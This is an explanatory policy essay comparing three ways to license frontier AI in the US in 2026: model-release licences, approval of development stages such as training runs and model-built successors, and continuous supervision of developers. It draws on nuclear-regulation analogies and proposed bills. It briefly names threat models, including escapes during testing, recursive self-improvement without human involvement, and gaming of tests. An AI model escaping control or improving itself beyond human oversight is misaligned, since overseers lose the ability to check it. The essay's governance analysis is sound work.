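The US government has come close to licensing models without passing a law. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the administration says companies take part by choice.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Also in June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

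The administration is formally right, since a company that skipped the tests would break no published rule. In practice, few companies would take the chance. A company whose model earns $500 million a month would lose about $317 million if the model were unavailable for 19 days, as Anthropic's models were. If refusing the tests raised the chance of a similar withdrawal by ten percentage points, refusing would cost the company $32 million on average. Cooperating might cost almost nothing if officials tested the model while the company finished its own checks. Still, with only one forced withdrawal and one request to go on, it is hard to tell how officials would treat a company that refused.

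The framework also lacks a published standard, which every reactor applicant can count on. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Democrats were still pressing the White House about the framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

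Keeping the test questions secret may be sensible, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but secrecy about the standard itself is harder to defend. A company that hasn't seen the standard can't try to prove that its model meets it, and outsiders can't judge whether officials treat competing companies alike.

So the 2026 system has something like prior permission and, as the Anthropic episode showed, something like revocation. But it doesn't visibly put the burden of proof on the developer. Inspection may be coming, because the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

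Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would put model licensing into law. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its release, and independent organisations would check the model. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the administration already does. Under a statute, companies could at least read the rules and challenge a decision. But a licence required only for release would still come too late to prevent break-ins during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

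### Approving a stage of development

Regulators can license a reactor's construction separately from its operation. An AI law could likewise require permission to start a large training run, to connect an unreleased model to the internet, or to let a model work on its successor.

The last of these is central to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation from the head of a company that David Sacks had accused of pursuing regulatory capture in 2025. Anthropic had earlier concentrated on measures such as transparency laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of that kind, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around published safety frameworks and incident reports. In June Amodei wrote that such measures "are not enough". The November outline has five principles, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names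 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
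- A speed limit would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way.

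A made-up example shows what the wait would do. Suppose the first model takes 180 days to build, and each model halves the time needed for the next. The sixth model would be ready after about 354 days, and the gap before it would be less than a week. If each model has to wait $w$ days before work on its successor begins, the sixth arrives after

$$354 + 5w \text{ days}$$

That is 424 days with Anthropic's wait, 654 with a 60-day wait and 804 with a 90-day wait. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers and older models could keep working during each wait. The wait also sets a minimum gap between models, so people have at least that long to test each one before it shapes the next.

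Companies could also argue about which models are "much stronger". A developer might build ten models in a row, each 10% better than the last on some measure, and claim that none of them had to wait. The tenth would be about 2.6 times as good as the original model on that measure. A waiting rule would need to apply to the total of small improvements, much as the NRC adds up small errors in its cladding calculations to prevent a similar problem.

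A waiting period differs from a licence because it ends whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. The proposed power to block models is closer to a licence. As Stanton quotes the proposal, the government could follow a defined administrative process to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". That seems to require officials to show that a model poses such a risk, as the FDA had to do with drugs under the 1938 law. Amodei's outline is early, and Congress could write the same power so that the developer bears the burden of proof.

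The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft from December, goes further than the MONITOR Act on development. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Officials could also limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace of launches David Robinson saw at OpenAI, OpenAI alone would release about five models by then.

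Limiting the pace of the whole industry is a different task from licensing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. Five companies could each pass every safety review while the industry moved faster than hospitals and power companies could fix their software. The NRC judges whether a plant is safe and doesn't decide how many plants the country should have. A limit on the industry's pace would work more like a fishing quota, and the government would have to decide how to divide it among companies.

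### Supervising the company

Licences for models and for stages of development both need a rule for which models are covered, usually a computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think such thresholds are already failing. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in a California bill of that year, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models of this type also do better with more computing time per question, which a threshold on training doesn't count.

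It is also hard to say how much computing a model took. Suppose the final training run used $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, earlier failed attempts used $2 \times 10^{25}$, and another model used $3 \times 10^{25}$ to generate training data. If the law counts only the final run, the model is under the threshold. If it counts all three, the total is $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and the company needs a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think such questions are unanswerable, but they expect that the answers will need constant revision and that companies will design their training around them.

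They propose *entity-based regulation*, which applies rules to a company because of what it is and does, regardless of the size of any one model. The trigger might be the company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The rules could cover practices that have little to do with a particular model, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its staff. Banks and insurers already work under such rules.

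A spending trigger can also cover the wrong companies. A threshold of $1 billion a year would include a company that spent $3 billion on dozens of medium-sized training runs but miss a startup that spent $200 million on one very capable model. It might also include a carmaker with a large self-driving programme, unless the law excluded AI built for a narrow task. California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have both trained a model above the computing threshold and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

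Entity-based regulation determines who has to follow the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict those rules should be, so their proposal could support anything from a yearly report to a full licence.

*Continuous supervision* lies in between. A bank examiner can see a bank's private records and press its managers to change a risky practice before it causes losses, without having to approve each loan. Peter Wills argues for a similar approach in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. This approach suits an industry whose products change every few months, because supervisors don't have to start again with each new product.

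*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal with no named author, would put teams of federal examiners inside the companies building the most advanced models. Its precedents are large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during a model's development. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or what a model may say. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they wouldn't need an invitation from the company.

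Federal agencies would have to agree on a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires before the examiners could judge anything. The proposal gives them six months to publish the scale. The idea comes from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels for laboratories. Those scales depend on facts people can identify in advance, such as how much radioactive material a building holds or which virus a laboratory stores. A model's level would depend on tests whose results are hard to interpret, so the first scale would probably be rough, as the first reactor standards were.

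Supervision would need fewer people than a full review of every launch. If the government placed 50 examiners at each of ten companies, it would need 500 people. At the NRC's standard rate of $337 an hour, and 1,500 hours per examiner, they would cost about $250 million a year. The 17 full reviews a year imagined earlier would take about 1,700 people and $850 million. Supervisors would examine each model less thoroughly than full reviewers would, but they would know the company better.

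The November proposal keeps the inspection part of nuclear licensing but does not require a company to get permission first. A full company licence would add that requirement and the power to revoke permission. It could also require a developer to carry insurance or hold enough assets to pay for some of the harm it might cause. The NRC already reviews a reactor applicant's finances, and no test of a model could replace that review.

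Revoking a company's licence is so drastic that a regulator might never do it. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, one plant stopped and its owner could continue its other business. If a regulator closed a frontier developer, every hospital and bank that used its models would lose them at once. The developer would know this and have less reason to fear losing its licence. A regulator would need smaller penalties, such as stopping a single training run.

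### How the three options compare

| | Model before release | Stage of development | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few developers, high costs** | Helps only if they release few models | Helps, since few can afford a large training run | Answers directly, since spending can decide who needs a licence |
| **Small chance of catastrophe** | Addresses misuse after release | Addresses escapes in testing and runaway self-improvement | Addresses careless practices, but could miss a dangerous model |
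| **Harm to outsiders** | Protects people whom users might harm | Also protects bystanders to a test | Can require insurance |
| **Reliance on the developer's analysis** | Tests the analysis against a finished model | Has little to test before training starts | Lets examiners see how staff produce the analysis |
| **Software objection** | Weakest answer, because the regulator must define "safe" for a model with many uses | Better, because ordinary software needs no such training run | Needs no definition of dangerous software, but may raise free-speech problems |
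| **Gaps** | Tests, internal use and theft before release | Small training runs, and changes after release | Small companies with dangerous models |
| **Prior permission** | Before each release | Before each chosen stage | Once, before frontier work begins |
| **Burden of proof** | On the developer, for each model | On the developer only if the law demands evidence and not just a wait | On the developer, for its practices |
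| **Inspection** | Mainly of test results | During training and internal use | Continuous |
| **Revocation** | Withdraws one model | Stops one activity | Stops the whole company |

The entries for the nuclear elements assume that Congress writes a full licence for each target, which most 2026 proposals don't do. A law can also combine the targets. Salvador's scheme requires permission both to train a model and to release it, and the SAFE AI Act would add evaluators who stay inside the company.

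A company licence best answers Khlaaf's complaint that AI has no distinct component to license, because the licence applies to the developer instead. But singling out developers could cause trouble in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, partly because it fell on only a few large newspapers. If judges decided that building a language model was like publishing, they might object in the same way to a licence that applied only to the five or ten biggest developers. Requiring permission to run a very large training job, which is similar to requiring a building permit, would probably be safer.

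After the theft in October, the government could withdraw the model, halt the company's training or close the company, but none of these would help much because the thief would still have the weights. Only security conditions that took effect before the theft could make a difference. Salvador would impose them before training begins, and an examiner at the company could check in September whether it was following them.
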